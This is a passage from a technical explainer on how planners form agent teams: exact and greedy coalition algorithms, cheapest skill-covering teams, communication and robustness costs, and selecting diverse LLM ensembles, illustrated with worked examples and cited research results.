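| 22 | 24.7 | 19.8 | 12.3 | 7.9 |
| 27 | 7,078 | 5,508 | 3,390 | not tested |

SEFAR has the best worst-case times up to 22 agents, the largest number in its tests. The 2026 paper doesn't compare SEFAR with SMART directly, but their times seem comparable because both papers used the same model of processor and report identical times for IDP and ODP. SEFAR isn't always faster, because ODP-IP beat it on one kind of random value and SMART beat ODP-IP on every kind.

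In the worst case, the running time of each of these solvers grows at least as fast as 3^n, where n is the number of agents. SMART takes just under an hour in the worst case for 27 agents. Each extra agent roughly triples that time, so 30 agents would take about a day and 40 would take about 170 years. Storing a value for every coalition of 40 agents would also require nearly 9 terabytes, at 8 bytes per value.

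For larger populations, planners use approximate methods. A simple one starts with every agent alone and repeatedly makes the merger that adds the most value, stopping when no merger adds any. An early merger can rule out a better division. Suppose there are four agents and only three possible teams have any value, with {2, 3} worth 5 and {1, 2} and {3, 4} worth 4 each. The method pairs 2 with 3 and stops at a total of 5, although {1, 2} and {3, 4} would total 8.

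*A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2025) presents SALDAE, which can undo such a mistake because it splits teams as well as merging them. It runs several searches in parallel. Whenever one finds a new best partition, SALDAE also examines the partitions on a path between the old best and the new one.

SALDAE can handle thousands of agents, but it doesn't guarantee how good its answer is. On problems small enough for an exact solver to find the best partition, SALDAE found it in about 66% of runs, while two earlier approximate methods found it in 17% and 6%. SALDAE's success rate varied from 26% to 100% depending on how the values were generated. When it missed, its total was often close to the best, and above 99% of it for several kinds of values. For hundreds or thousands of agents, Taguelmimt and colleagues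 could compare it only with other approximate methods, and it usually did better or about as well. It is unknown how far any of these methods fall short of the best at that scale.

### Who supplies the values?

All these times exclude getting the coalitions' values. Twenty agents can form 1,048,575 coalitions, so measuring every value at one minute each would take about two years. If a coalition's value could be anything, a planner that skips even one coalition can't be sure it has found the best partition. In practice, a planner usually has to estimate the values from past work, which is a separate problem that faster solvers don't help with.

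One way to avoid listing a value for every possible team is to assume that a team's value depends only on the skills its members have between them. Suppose a team that can only code is worth 2, a team that can only test is worth 1 and a team that can do both is worth 8. Of twenty agents, seven can only code, nine can only test and four can do both. The planner needs three values instead of about a million, one for each possible team, and it can find the best division by counting. The four agents with both skills work alone, seven coders pair up with seven testers and the two remaining testers work alone. The total is 11 × 8 + 2 × 1 = 90. A twelfth team worth 8 is impossible because only eleven agents can code.

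When a team's value depends on which tasks it has the skills for, Rahwan and colleagues describe a method that is fast if there are few tasks and the pattern of shared skills is close to a tree. In the worst case, every agent has a unique skill, and the planner again needs a full table of the value of every possible team. The description of skills and tasks also has to be accurate. The model in the coding example leaves out coordination costs, since it assumes a second coder neither raises nor lowers a team's value.

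A planner can also sort agents into types and let a team's value depend on how many of each type it contains. The twenty agents above fall into three types, which gives 8 × 10 × 5 − 1 = 399 possible kinds of team. This allows for coordination overhead, since a team with two coders can have a different value from a team with one. A dynamic programme over types has solved problems with 100 agents and five types in seconds.

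A planner can also give each agent a value and each pair a bonus or penalty for working together. Describing twenty agents then takes only 210 numbers, but the description misses effects that appear only in teams of three or more. In the three-agent example, the agents' individual values add up to 11, and the pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} have bonuses of 2, −1 and 1, so the model predicts 13 for all three together. The true value is 12, so the model wrongly ties the full team for first place with the division into {1, 2} and {3}, which is worth 13.

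The search can still be hard when the planner has fewer values to consider. *Towards Less Greedy Quantum Coalition Structure Generation in Induced Subgraph Games* (Nüßlein, Schuman and colleagues, 2024) studies a version where only the links between pairs of agents have values, and this problem is still NP-complete. The paper explores solving it with quantum annealers, machines that use quantum effects to search for good solutions, but the promise of this approach depends on the hardware becoming less sensitive to noise.

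Limiting team size reduces the burden more directly. With at most three members per team, twenty agents can form 1,350 possible teams, and with at most four they can form 6,195. If teams can have at most two members, the task becomes a matching problem, which well-known algorithms solve quickly and exactly. With a limit of three, the task is NP-complete again, because set packing is NP-complete even for sets of three.

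A size limit may also exclude the best partition. An early method by Shehory and Kraus considers only coalitions up to a chosen size, and Rahwan and colleagues note that its guarantee is relative only to other partitions within that limit. The limit does no harm if large teams work badly anyway, but if the task needs a large team, the planner may miss a better partition without detecting it.

### When teams affect one another

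So far, a team's value has depended only on its own members. Suppose instead that agent 3 competes with the others for customers. Alone, it is worth 3 if agents 1 and 2 work separately but only 1 if they form a team. The partition {1, 2}, {3} is now worth 11 instead of 13. The best total is 12, which the planner can get by putting all three together or by pairing 2 with 3.

The planner now needs a value for each team in each partition that contains it. For ten agents, this means 562,595 values instead of 1,023. The dynamic programme no longer works, because the best way to divide one group of agents may depend on how the others are grouped. As Rahwan and colleagues explain, if teams can affect each other's values in any way, a planner has to check every partition, because the last one left could be worth far more than the rest.

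The problem is easier when mergers affect outsiders in only one direction. If a merger never harms outsiders, as when countries cut pollution together, a team does best when everyone else forms a single team. The planner can therefore see each coalition at its highest value by searching the partitions into one or two teams, and the guarantee of a factor of n still holds. If a merger never helps outsiders, as when firms collude against their competitors, a team does best when everyone outside it works alone. The planner then searches the partitions with at most one team of two or more agents. There are roughly 2^n of these, about twice as many as before, but the guarantee improves to a factor of n/2, rounded up.

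## How does a planner find the cheapest team able to do a task?

A planner with a single task can hire only the few agents it needs and leave the rest idle. In the simplest version of this problem, each agent charges a fee and has some of the skills the task requires, and the planner wants the cheapest team that covers every required skill. Mathematicians call this the set cover problem.

Suppose a report requires searching, coding and translating, and five agents are available:

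| Agent | Skills | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| D | searching | 2 |
| E | coding | 3 |
| F | translating | 6 |
| G | all three | 7 |
| H | all three | 9 |

The cheapest team is G alone, at 7.

### The greedy rule

Five agents can form only 31 teams, so a planner can check them all. Fifty agents can form about 10^15. The usual shortcut is a greedy rule, which repeatedly hires the agent with the lowest fee per missing skill:

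- At the start, D costs 2 for one skill, while G costs 7/3, or about 2.33, for each of three. The planner hires D.
- Coding and translating are still missing. E costs 3 for one of them, and G now costs 3.5 for each. The planner hires E.
- Only translating is missing. F costs 6 and G costs 7, so the planner hires F.

The total is 11, 57% more than G's fee. Each hire was the best bargain at the time, but it left fewer skills for G to supply, which raised G's fee per skill still needed.

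If the task needs m skills, the greedy team costs at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m times as much as the cheapest team. That factor is 1.83 for three skills, 2.93 for ten and 5.19 for a hundred, and it grows like the natural logarithm of m.

To see why, let C be the cost of the cheapest team. When j skills are missing, that team could supply them all for C, so at least one of its members must offer missing skills for at most C/j each, and the greedy planner never pays more than this per skill. The first skill costs it at most C/m, the second at most C/(m − 1), and the last at most C. Adding these up gives the bound. The example would come very close to the bound if G's fee were 6.01, because the planner would still hire D, E and F and pay 1.83 times the lowest possible cost.

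For long lists of skills, no fast method can guarantee a much better factor unless fast methods exist for NP-complete problems. When the list is short, a planner can find the cheapest team even among many agents. It considers the agents one at a time and records the cheapest way found so far to cover each subset of the skills. Ten skills have 1,024 subsets, so a thousand agents require about a million steps. This works because a team's cost is the sum of its members' fees.

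### Adding the cost of communication

A cheap team may consist of people who can't work together. Lappas and colleagues represent the candidates as points in a network, where a link with a low weight joins two people who collaborate easily. The distance between two people is the total weight along the shortest path between them. Their paper measures a team's communication cost in two ways:

- the diameter, which is the largest distance between any two members
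- the minimum spanning tree, which is the lowest total weight of links that keeps the whole team connected

Finding the best team is NP-complete under either measure. For the diameter, Lappas and colleagues use an algorithm called RarestFirst, which starts from the skill that the fewest people have. Suppose a task needs a translator, a coder and a designer. The translators are T and U, the coders are K, L and M, and the designers are P, Q and R. The network has seven links:

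| Link | Weight |
|---|---|
| T–K | 3 |
| T–P | 3 |
| T–L | 4 |
| T–Q | 4 |
| L–Q | 1 |
| U–M | 2 |
| U–R | 5 |

The algorithm runs as follows:

1. List the people who have each skill. There are two translators, three coders and three designers, so translating is the rarest skill.
2. For each translator, find the nearest coder and the nearest designer. For T these are K and P, both at distance 3. For U they are M at 2 and R at 5.
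3. Note the larger of the two distances, which is 3 for T and 5 for U.
4. Choose the translator with the smaller figure, T, together with K and P. If the shortest path to a chosen member runs through other people, add them to the team as intermediaries.

K and P have no direct link and have to communicate through T, so the team's diameter is 6. T, L and Q would have been a better team, with a diameter of 4. RarestFirst doesn't choose it because the algorithm compares only distances from the translator.

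The diameter it finds is at most twice the smallest possible diameter. Every team needs someone with the rarest skill, and that person's distance to the nearest holder of any other required skill can't exceed the team's diameter. The figure in step 4 is therefore no larger than the smallest possible diameter. Any two members of the chosen team can reach each other through the starting person, so they are at most twice that figure apart.

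The diameter is an odd measure because extra members don't increase it as long as they aren't too far away. A spanning tree grows with each person added. For the spanning-tree measure, Lappas and colleagues tried covering the skills first, without looking at the network, and then connecting the chosen people. They also tried doing both at once by adding an artificial point to the network for each required skill, linking that point to everyone who has the skill, and looking for a low-weight tree that joins all the artificial points. Any such tree has to pass through somebody with each skill.

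The algorithms were tested on computer science publications listed in the DBLP database in April 2006. The network had 5,508 authors, and an author's skills were the words that appeared in the titles of at least two of their papers. Two authors were linked if they had written at least two papers together. The link had a lower weight if joint papers made up more of their combined output. The tasks were random sets of 2 to 20 words, with 100 tasks for each size.

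RarestFirst found teams with much smaller diameters than a greedy method that weighed newly covered skills against communication cost. Its teams were often large, as expected, because diameter doesn't measure the number of members. Covering the skills first often produced a team whose members had no connection to one another, even when a connected team existed.

In a second test, each task was the set of words in a famous paper's title. For Sergey Brin and Larry Page's paper on the design of Google, RarestFirst selected seven people, none of them Brin or Page. For the paper that introduced conditional random fields, a method for labelling sequences, it selected only Andrew McCallum, one of the paper's three authors. Lappas and colleagues regard the overlap with real teams as support for their approach, but the support is weak because having used the words in a title before is a poor guide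 to whether someone could write the paper. The main experiment measured how well the algorithms minimise communication costs and did not measure how good the teams' work would be.

### Fees and communication together

Kargar and colleagues include both fees and distances by moving the fees onto the links. The new cost of a link between u and v is

(1 − λ) × (fee of u + fee of v) + 2λ × distance between u and v

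where λ sets the balance, as in their weighted sum described earlier. A project with p skills has p places to fill, and each place belongs to p − 1 pairs. Adding up the new link costs over all pairs therefore counts each fee p − 1 times, which is exactly what the weighted sum requires. An algorithm designed to minimise distances can now minimise the combined cost, and it keeps its guarantee of at most twice the optimum.

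The most accurate of their fast methods has no such guarantee. It starts once from each person with a required skill and fills the other places one by one, each time adding the person with the lowest combination of fee and average distance to everyone already chosen. In the network above, if fees are ignored, starting from L produces the better team of T, L and Q.

Kargar and colleagues tested the methods on a similar DBLP network, with an author's number of publications as the fee. For projects with four skills and equal weight on the two costs, this method came within 0.3% of the best possible team. For six skills, it took 63 milliseconds, while an exhaustive search took almost 24 minutes. The projects were randomly generated, so the small gap doesn't rule out large errors on a particular network.

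When tasks arrive one by one, a planner that always chooses the cheapest team would send every report to G. The planner doesn't know what will arrive next, so giving G a job that D could have done may leave G overloaded when a harder one comes in. The fair-workload method of Anagnostopoulos and co-authors (2012) also keeps communication costs low, but Kargar and colleagues point out that it leaves out fees.

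A simple way to spread the work is to raise an agent's notional price each time the planner hires it. Suppose the price doubles each time. The first report goes to G at 7, which raises G's notional price to 14. The second report then goes to H at 9, the third to D, E and F at 11, and the fourth to G again. The actual fees total 34, compared with 28 if G wrote all four reports.

### Teams that can lose a member

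The cheapest team usually has no spare capacity, so if G drops out, nobody is left to do the report. Okimoto, Schwind and colleagues (2015), in *How to Form a Task-Oriented Robust Team*, call a team k-robust if it can still do everything required after losing any k of its members. This means more than k members must have each required skill, because losing k members can leave a skill uncovered if and only if k or fewer members have it.

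For the report, the costs are:

| Losses the team must survive | Cheapest team | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | G | 7 |
| 1 | G, H | 16 |
| 2 | D, E, F, G, H | 27 |

Protecting the team against the loss of one agent more than doubles the cost. A greedy planner would pay even more. With two places to fill for each skill, it hires whichever agent charges the lowest fee per unfilled place, so it chooses D, G, E and F for a total of 18.

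In an example from Okimoto and colleagues with six agents and five required abilities, the cheapest team costs 7. The cheapest 1-robust team, which can lose any one member and still do the task, costs 17. Two of the abilities have only two holders each, and one agent, whose fee is 9, has both. The cheapest team can leave that agent out, but a 1-robust team can't, because it needs at least two holders of every ability. The extra cost of robustness therefore depends heavily on the rarest abilities.

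Finding a k-robust team within a budget is NP-complete, but so is finding an ordinary one, so Okimoto and colleagues describe robustness as computationally "for free" in some sense. Their algorithm lists the cheapest team for every achievable level of robustness. With 30 agents and three required abilities, it found about 12 teams and took about four and a half minutes on average, while checking every team took 53 minutes.

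A buyer may not need full robustness. *Algorithms for partially robust team formation* (Schwind, Demirović and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an exhibition with a budget of 900 for guides. Half the visitors speak Chinese, 40% speak Japanese and 10% speak French. The cheapest team that covers all three costs 330, and one that still covers them after losing any two guides costs 970, which is over budget. Three guides who speak both Chinese and Japanese, plus one who speaks French, cost 690. If any two of these four are absent, at least 90% of visitors still have a guide who speaks their language.

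Another option is to plan for repairs. Two guides who each speak one or two languages can cover everything for 330, but replacing both would cost another 330. Three guides with one language each cost 350, and replacing any two costs at most 230. But visitors have no guide in some languages until the replacements arrive. Partial robustness and planned repairs are both harder to compute than full robustness, because the planner can't just count the holders of each skill.

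All these methods protect a team against missing members, but not against a member that stays and does the work badly. A team of software agents can also be less protected than its size suggests. If G and H run on the same LLM service, a single outage removes both.

### What a member costs in a language-model team

In a team of LLM agents, most of the fee pays for the text that the models read and write. Adding an agent also creates work for the others, which must read and answer its messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured this extra work in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the six benchmarks included web research, financial analysis and software repair. Every system had the same tools and prompts.

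The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs. In a decentralised team, agents debate with one another. In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the work and checks the results. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its members also exchange messages directly. A turn is one round of reasoning and response, and the last column shows the number of turns divided by the success rate.

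| System | Turns per task | Success rate | Turns per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 46.6% | 15 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 37.0% | 31 |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 47.7% | 55 |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 46.3% | 60 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 45.2% | 98 |

Averaged over these tasks, a debating team took 19 more turns than a single agent and gained about one percentage point. Results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, where agents could study news, company filings and operations separately, centralised teams succeeded 63% of the time and single agents 35%. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, centralised teams succeeded 28% of the time and single agents 57%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns. The centralised team gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although neither job needed its own agent.

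More turns don't necessarily cost proportionally more. Kim and colleagues report giving every system the same total of about 4,800 tokens (word fragments) to reason with per attempt, so larger teams split that total into smaller pieces. But they also report that a single agent achieved five times as much success per 1,000 tokens as a hybrid team. These two statements are hard to reconcile because the success rates are almost equal, so the turn counts are the safer measure of coordination.

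Kim and colleagues also fitted a curve to the average number of turns for a team of n agents:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

This gives about 36 turns for four agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten. On this curve, cutting a team from six agents to four removes a third of the members and almost half the turns. The estimate is rough because the curve combines different team structures and the figures for larger teams are extrapolated.

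### Choosing LLM agents within a budget

A planner can save money by using fewer agents, cheaper ones, or a different team for each question. BAMAS, the budgeted method described earlier, selects its models before the work starts. Kim and colleagues cite a system by Zhang and co-authors that instead searches for a suitable configuration for each question. That system performed as well as or better than other approaches at 6% to 45% of their cost. If easy questions need only a small team, the saving depends on how many questions are easy, which would explain the wide range.

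Replacing some strong models with cheaper ones can reduce quality. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on a web research benchmark. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher, and Kim and colleagues attribute most of that gain to the stronger member.

It also matters which role goes to the cheaper model. In centralised teams of models from each of the three companies, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers scored 0.42, while an all-strong team scored 0.32. OpenAI's and Google's models showed no such gain over all-strong teams, so a planner can't assume that a cheap orchestrator won't hurt performance.

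### When having a skill isn't enough

Set cover treats a skill as something an agent either has or lacks. Andrejczuk and colleagues object that this assumes anyone with a skill is good enough at it, and so ignores the quality of the work. The cheapest team that covers the required skills may therefore do poor work, and the planner has no way to detect this.

The objection is especially serious for LLM agents because a general-purpose model will attempt almost any task, so it can be listed as having every skill. The cheapest team that covers the required skills is then a single copy of the cheapest model, even if its answers are bad.

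Lappas and colleagues suggest grading the skills. Each agent has a level in each skill, the task sets a minimum level, and an agent counts as having a skill only if it reaches the minimum. This turns the graded problem into an ordinary covering problem, so the same algorithms apply.

Suppose G and H both search and code well but translate badly. If the report requires a minimum level of translation skill, neither can do it alone. Hiring G and F together costs 13. The cheapest team is now D, E and F, the specialists that the greedy planner hired by mistake, who cost 11.

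Minimum levels address much of the objection if the ratings are accurate and the planner knows what level the task needs. For LLM teams, a planner could also set a minimum success rate for the whole team. In Kim and colleagues' results for financial analysis, a single agent would meet a minimum of 30%, but meeting 50% would require a team. On the Minecraft task, a single agent would meet either minimum.

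A floor still gives no credit for work above the minimum, so a planner choosing between a translator who barely qualifies and an excellent one always takes the cheaper. In *On the Team Selection Problem*, Vojnović and Yun (2016) drop the coverage requirement and choose the team whose output value most exceeds its hiring cost. They prove that a greedy rule guarantees a certain fraction of the best possible profit, provided that each extra member adds less value than the one before and costs at least as much. The first condition fails when two agents are useless apart but valuable together, and a planner that hires one agent at a time then has no reason to hire either.

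## How does a planner find the team that will do best?

A planner can often find the best team by choosing the best individual agents within its budget. This can fail even when the planner knows exactly how good each agent is, because a team's result also depends on how its members' strengths and mistakes combine.

Suppose three models answer ten yes-or-no questions and the majority decides. The table shows three possible teams.

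| Members' own accuracy | Questions each member gets wrong | Team's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% each | 9, 10 / 9, 10 / 9, 10 | 80% |
| 70% each | 1, 2, 3 / 4, 5, 6 / 7, 8, 9 | 100% |
| 70% each | 1, 2, 3 / 1, 2, 4 / 3, 4, 5 | 60% |

The three strong models fail on the same questions, so voting doesn't make them more accurate. The second team's models are weaker, but no two of them fail on the same question, so the majority is always right. The third team's members also differ from one another, but two of them are wrong on each of questions 1 to 4, so voting makes the team worse than any of its members.

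The second row shows an ideal case, in which three models make their mistakes independently. If each is 70% accurate, the majority is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, slightly less than the strong team's 80%. If each is 75% accurate, the probability rises to 0.844. To beat the strong team, weaker members must therefore be only slightly weaker, or their errors must overlap less than chance would produce.

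### Synergy graphs

Trying every possible team to find the best one is rarely practical. *Modeling and Learning Synergy for Team Formation with Heterogeneous Agents* (Liemhetcharat and Veloso, 2012) uses the results of teams of two and three agents to predict how larger teams will perform. Its model, the synergy graph, represents each agent as a point and joins some of the points with links. The distance between two agents is the smallest number of links on a path between them, and a short distance means they work well together. Each agent also has a capability, a normal distribution (bell curve) whose mean is the agent's typical performance and whose variance measures how much that performance fluctuates.

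A pair's score is the sum of the two capabilities multiplied by a weight that falls with distance, such as 1 divided by the distance. A team's score is the average over all its pairs.

In an example from the 2012 paper, agents a1 and a2 each have a mean capability of 5, a4 has 20 and a3 has 23. Agents a1, a2 and a4 are all directly linked to one another. Agent a3 is four links away from a1 and a2, and three from a4.

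| Team | Scores of its pairs | Team's mean score |
|---|---|---|
| a1, a2 | 10 | 10 |
| a1, a2, a3 | 10, 28/4 = 7, 28/4 = 7 | 8 |
| a1, a2, a4 | 10, 25, 25 | 20 |
| a3, a4 | 43/3 | 14.3 |
| a1, a4 | 25 | 25 |

Adding a3, the most capable agent, to a1 and a2 lowers their score from 10 to 8. Adding the slightly less capable a4 instead raises it to 20. The two most capable agents, a3 and a4, do worse together than a4 does with a1.

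The planner can also take risk into account by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean, or subtracting it. The variances of a1 and a2 add to 3, so the pair's standard deviation is about 1.7. A risk-seeking planner might add 0.67 standard deviations and rate the pair at 11.2, while a risk-averse one might subtract the same amount and rate it at 8.8. If a task has several parts, each agent has a separate distribution for each part.

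Because a team's score is an average over its pairs, no team can have a higher mean score than its best pair. For a task with one part, a planner that looks only at means would therefore never choose a third member, as the table shows. Liemhetcharat and Veloso mostly avoid this problem by assuming that the team's size is known in advance, as it is for a sports team or an ambulance crew. When the size is unknown, they suggest trying every one, but for a one-part task that search would always end with a pair.

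The planner starts without knowing the graph or the capabilities, and learns them by watching small groups do the task. Suppose a1 and a2 score 3, 4 and 5 in three attempts, which gives a mean of 4 and a variance of 1. If the two have a direct link, their mean capabilities must add up to 4 and their variances to 1. Each group provides equations like these. The learning algorithm then works as follows:

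1. Draw a random graph that connects all the agents.
2. Find the capabilities that best fit the equations for that graph.
3. Calculate how likely the observed scores would be if the graph and capabilities were correct.
4. Add or remove one link, and repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. Keep the change if the observations become more likely, and occasionally even if they don't, so that the search doesn't get stuck. Then return to step 4.

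With three agents, every graph fits the average scores of the pairs equally well, because three pairs give three equations for three unknown means. With ten agents, 45 pairs give 45 equations for only ten unknown means, so a wrong graph will usually fit badly.

In the first tests, a hidden synergy graph generated the scores. The algorithm received 100 results from every pair and every group of three, then chose a team of five. On a scale from 0 for the worst possible team to 100 for the best, its choices averaged at least 99.8 for populations of six to ten agents. When the task had five parts, the average fell to about 90 and varied widely. These tests show that the algorithm can recover a synergy graph where one exists, but they don't show that a synergy graph describes real teams.

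A harder test used simulated robots that chain their actions, each with its own chance of success. The synergy graph was only an approximation here, but the teams chosen with it still averaged between 93 and 97. ASyMTRe, an earlier method for building robot teams, averaged 59 to 64 even though it had the true probabilities. Liemhetcharat and Veloso note that ASyMTRe was designed to plan the robots' actions as well, and to produce a set number of outputs rather than as many as possible, so the comparison favours their method. According to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, Liemhetcharat's doctoral research also included tests of synergy graphs on real robots, including NAO humanoids and Lego Mindstorms.

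Learning the graph takes a lot of data. Ten agents can form 165 pairs and threes and 252 teams of five, so testing every team of five directly would take only about 50% more results than testing the pairs and threes. In larger populations, testing pairs and threes needs far fewer results, since thirty agents can form 4,495 pairs and threes but 142,506 teams of five.

The distances may also change as agents get used to one another. In *Team Formation with Learning Agents that Improve Coordination* (2014), Liemhetcharat and Veloso considered a planner that has a limited number of training sessions to give to pairs of agents, who coordinate better with practice, before it picks the final team. Andrejczuk and colleagues explain that pairs improve at different rates, so which pairs the planner trains has a large effect on the final team. The planner may do better to give more sessions to a pair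 that starts badly but learns fast than to one that is already good.

### Diversity against strength

A synergy graph shows which agents do well together, but not why. One reason voting agents may do well together is that they are good at different things. In 2013, Marcolino, Jiang and Tambe asked in *Multi-agent Team Formation* when a diverse team of voters can beat a uniform team, made up of copies of the strongest agent.

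Earlier models of voting gave each agent a fixed probability of being right, and under that assumption diversity has no advantage. Marcolino and colleagues let the probability depend on the situation. In their simplest example, five agents face four equally common situations, and 1 means that the agent chooses the best action:

| Agent | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 | Situation 4 | Average |
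|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

In every situation, three of the five agents choose the best action, so the team's vote always picks that action. A team made up only of copies of agent 1 fails in situation 2, however many copies vote.

The paper's first theorem covers teams that vote by plurality and break ties at random. A diverse team can be the best possible only if at least one available agent does better than the overall strongest agent in at least one situation. Doing better means having a higher probability of choosing the best action or a lower probability of choosing some bad one. The proof starts from the fact that in any single situation, whatever the vote so far, adding another copy of the agent that is strongest there helps the best action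 at least as much as adding any other agent. So if the same agent is strongest in every situation, copies of it form the best team in all of them.

This condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a strong agent is right in nine situations out of ten and a weak agent is right only in the tenth. The condition holds because the weak agent is better in one situation. But a team of three strong agents is right 90% of the time, and replacing one of them with a weak agent leaves that figure unchanged, while replacing two lowers it to 10%. Marcolino and colleagues say that sufficient conditions depend on the game the agents are playing.

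Later accounts blur the difference between a necessary and a sufficient condition. Andrejczuk and colleagues write in their survey that a diverse team can beat copies of the strongest agent "if" some agent is better in at least one situation, which reads like a sufficient condition. They then conclude that a team must be heterogeneous to perform at its best. The theorem doesn't support that conclusion, because it shows only that diversity has no advantage when the condition fails.

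Marcolino and colleagues tested the idea with six programs that play the board game Go: Fuego (the strongest), two weakened variants of Fuego, GnuGo, Pachi and MoGo. They first checked the condition on 100 board positions, estimating the best move in each by giving Fuego 50 times its usual thinking time. Each of the other programs was more likely than the ordinary Fuego to find that move in 17% to 26% of the positions, although the difference was statistically significant in only 6% to 12%.

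The teams then played 1,000 games on a small board against Fuego. With a database of opening moves, the diverse team of six won significantly more often than six copies of Fuego. Without the database, the difference was not significant. The result shows that a diverse team can outperform copies of a stronger program in a real game, but it depended on the set-up and came from only one pool of six programs.

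How the team settles ties also matters. In a simulation with 1,200 random teams of four, Marcolino and colleagues fitted a team's strength to its members' average strength s and their diversity d. With ties broken at random, the fitted formula was

team strength = −0.09 + 1.48s + 0.45d

When ties went to whichever agent was strongest in the situation at hand, it became

team strength = 0.09 + 0.92s + 1.29d

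Diversity helps a team much more when there is a way to tell which member to trust in each situation. The Go teams had no way to tell during a game, so the researchers broke ties in favour of the strongest program overall.

In a follow-up, *The power of teams that disagree*, Soriano Marcolino, Xu and colleagues (2015) prove in a new model that diverse teams get better as the number of possible actions grows. A likely reason is that mistakes spread over more options, so fewer of them coincide. But on a yes-or-no question, two members who are wrong always give the same answer.

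### Choosing language models by how they fail

A planner choosing a team of language models can measure how they fail by giving them all the same test. *Which Models Work Well Together* (Teng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents C²-MAS, a method that selects a team using three measurements: each model's accuracy, how much the models' errors overlap, and how differently they spread their confidence over the possible answers.

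For the overlap of errors, the method uses a statistic called Yule's Q. Let N11 be the number of questions that both models get right, N00 the number that both get wrong, and N10 and N01 the numbers that only one of them gets right. Then

Q = (N11 × N00 − N10 × N01) / (N11 × N00 + N10 × N01)

Q is positive when two models tend to fail together, zero when their errors are independent and negative when they tend to fail separately. In each of these invented pairs, both models get 80 questions out of 100 right:

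| Both right | Only the first | Only the second | Both wrong | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.75 |
| 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| 62 | 18 | 18 | 2 | −0.45 |

A planner that looks only at accuracy can't tell these pairs apart.

Yule's Q depends only on whether each model is right or wrong, so it doesn't measure whether models choose the same wrong answer. Suppose the correct answer is A, and each of three models gives A a probability of 0.4 and one wrong answer 0.6. If that wrong answer is B for all three, the average is 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so the team answers B. If it is B for one model, C for another and D for the third, the average is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each of the others, so the team answers A even though each model alone would be wrong.

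To capture this, C²-MAS measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two models' probabilities p and r:

divergence = H(m) − (H(p) + H(r))/2

Here m is the average of p and r, and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. With entropy in bits, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. In the example, two models that both prefer B have a divergence of 0, while a model that prefers B and one that prefers C have a divergence of 0.6.

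The method averages these quantities over a team's members or pairs and combines them:

score = z(average accuracy) + 0.13 × z(1 − average Q) + 0.05 × z(average divergence)

The function z puts the three terms on a common scale by measuring how far each lies from the pool average, in standard errors. Accuracy comes from the task in question, while Q and the divergence are averaged over several tasks because estimates for a single task are noisy. The weights strongly favour accuracy, so a team that is one unit lower in accuracy needs almost eight more units of separation between its errors to compensate.

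The search is greedy. It starts once from each model in the pool, repeatedly adds the model that raises the score most until the team is full, and keeps the best team found. In the experiments, scoring every possible team would have taken less work, because eleven models form only 165 teams of three, while the greedy search calculates 209 scores. With 100 models and teams of five, the greedy search would need about 39,000 scores instead of 75 million.

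Teng and colleagues used 11 open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2, and seven multiple-choice benchmarks in subjects such as science, medicine and logic. The table shows average accuracy for two ways of combining the members' answers. One averages the probabilities the members assign to each answer, and the other, called stacking, uses practice questions to learn how much weight to give each member.

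| How the planner chose the team | Averaging | Stacking |
|---|---|---|
| Three random models | 69.97% | 71.94% |
| The three most accurate models | 74.79% | 74.72% |
| C²-MAS | 75.45% | 75.52% |

With stacking, teams chosen by accuracy score 2.8 points higher than random teams. C²-MAS, which also considers diversity, adds another 0.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.16). This small gain comes from only three of the seven benchmarks, where it averaged 1.9 points. On the other four, C²-MAS chose the same team as selection by accuracy alone. On six further benchmarks, C²-MAS beat selection by accuracy by 0.3 points, while the three most accurate models beat random teams by 5.3.

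If a planner already knows how accurate each model is on the task, knowing how their errors overlap helps only a little in this kind of pool. Diversity can still help, but a team of the three most accurate models already has some. Measuring the overlap is useful when the leading models are near-duplicates. Qwen3 and Gemma 2 tended to answer alike, and the method's gains came from replacing a redundant strong model with one that was nearly as accurate but made different errors. GPT-4o, a larger commercial model from 2024, scored 79.1% alone, so a planner with access to it would have gained more by using it than by choosing carefully among the small models.

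Teng and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition for diversity to help, which the Go theorem didn't provide. In a simplified model with three members and four possible answers, the diverse team wins if the benefit of fewer shared errors and greater divergence exceeds the loss in members' accuracy by a certain margin.

Other methods combine accuracy and overlap into a single measure. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) build a team by adding one model at a time, each time choosing the one whose answers provide the most new information about the correct answer. On three datasets, this method beat the methods they compared it with at the same number of queries. They also show that correlated errors set a lower limit on the team's error rate, which explains why adding more models eventually stops helping.

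### One strong model instead of a team

A planner can also ask the best model several times. A language model's answers vary between attempts, so repeated sampling provides some diversity without adding weaker members.

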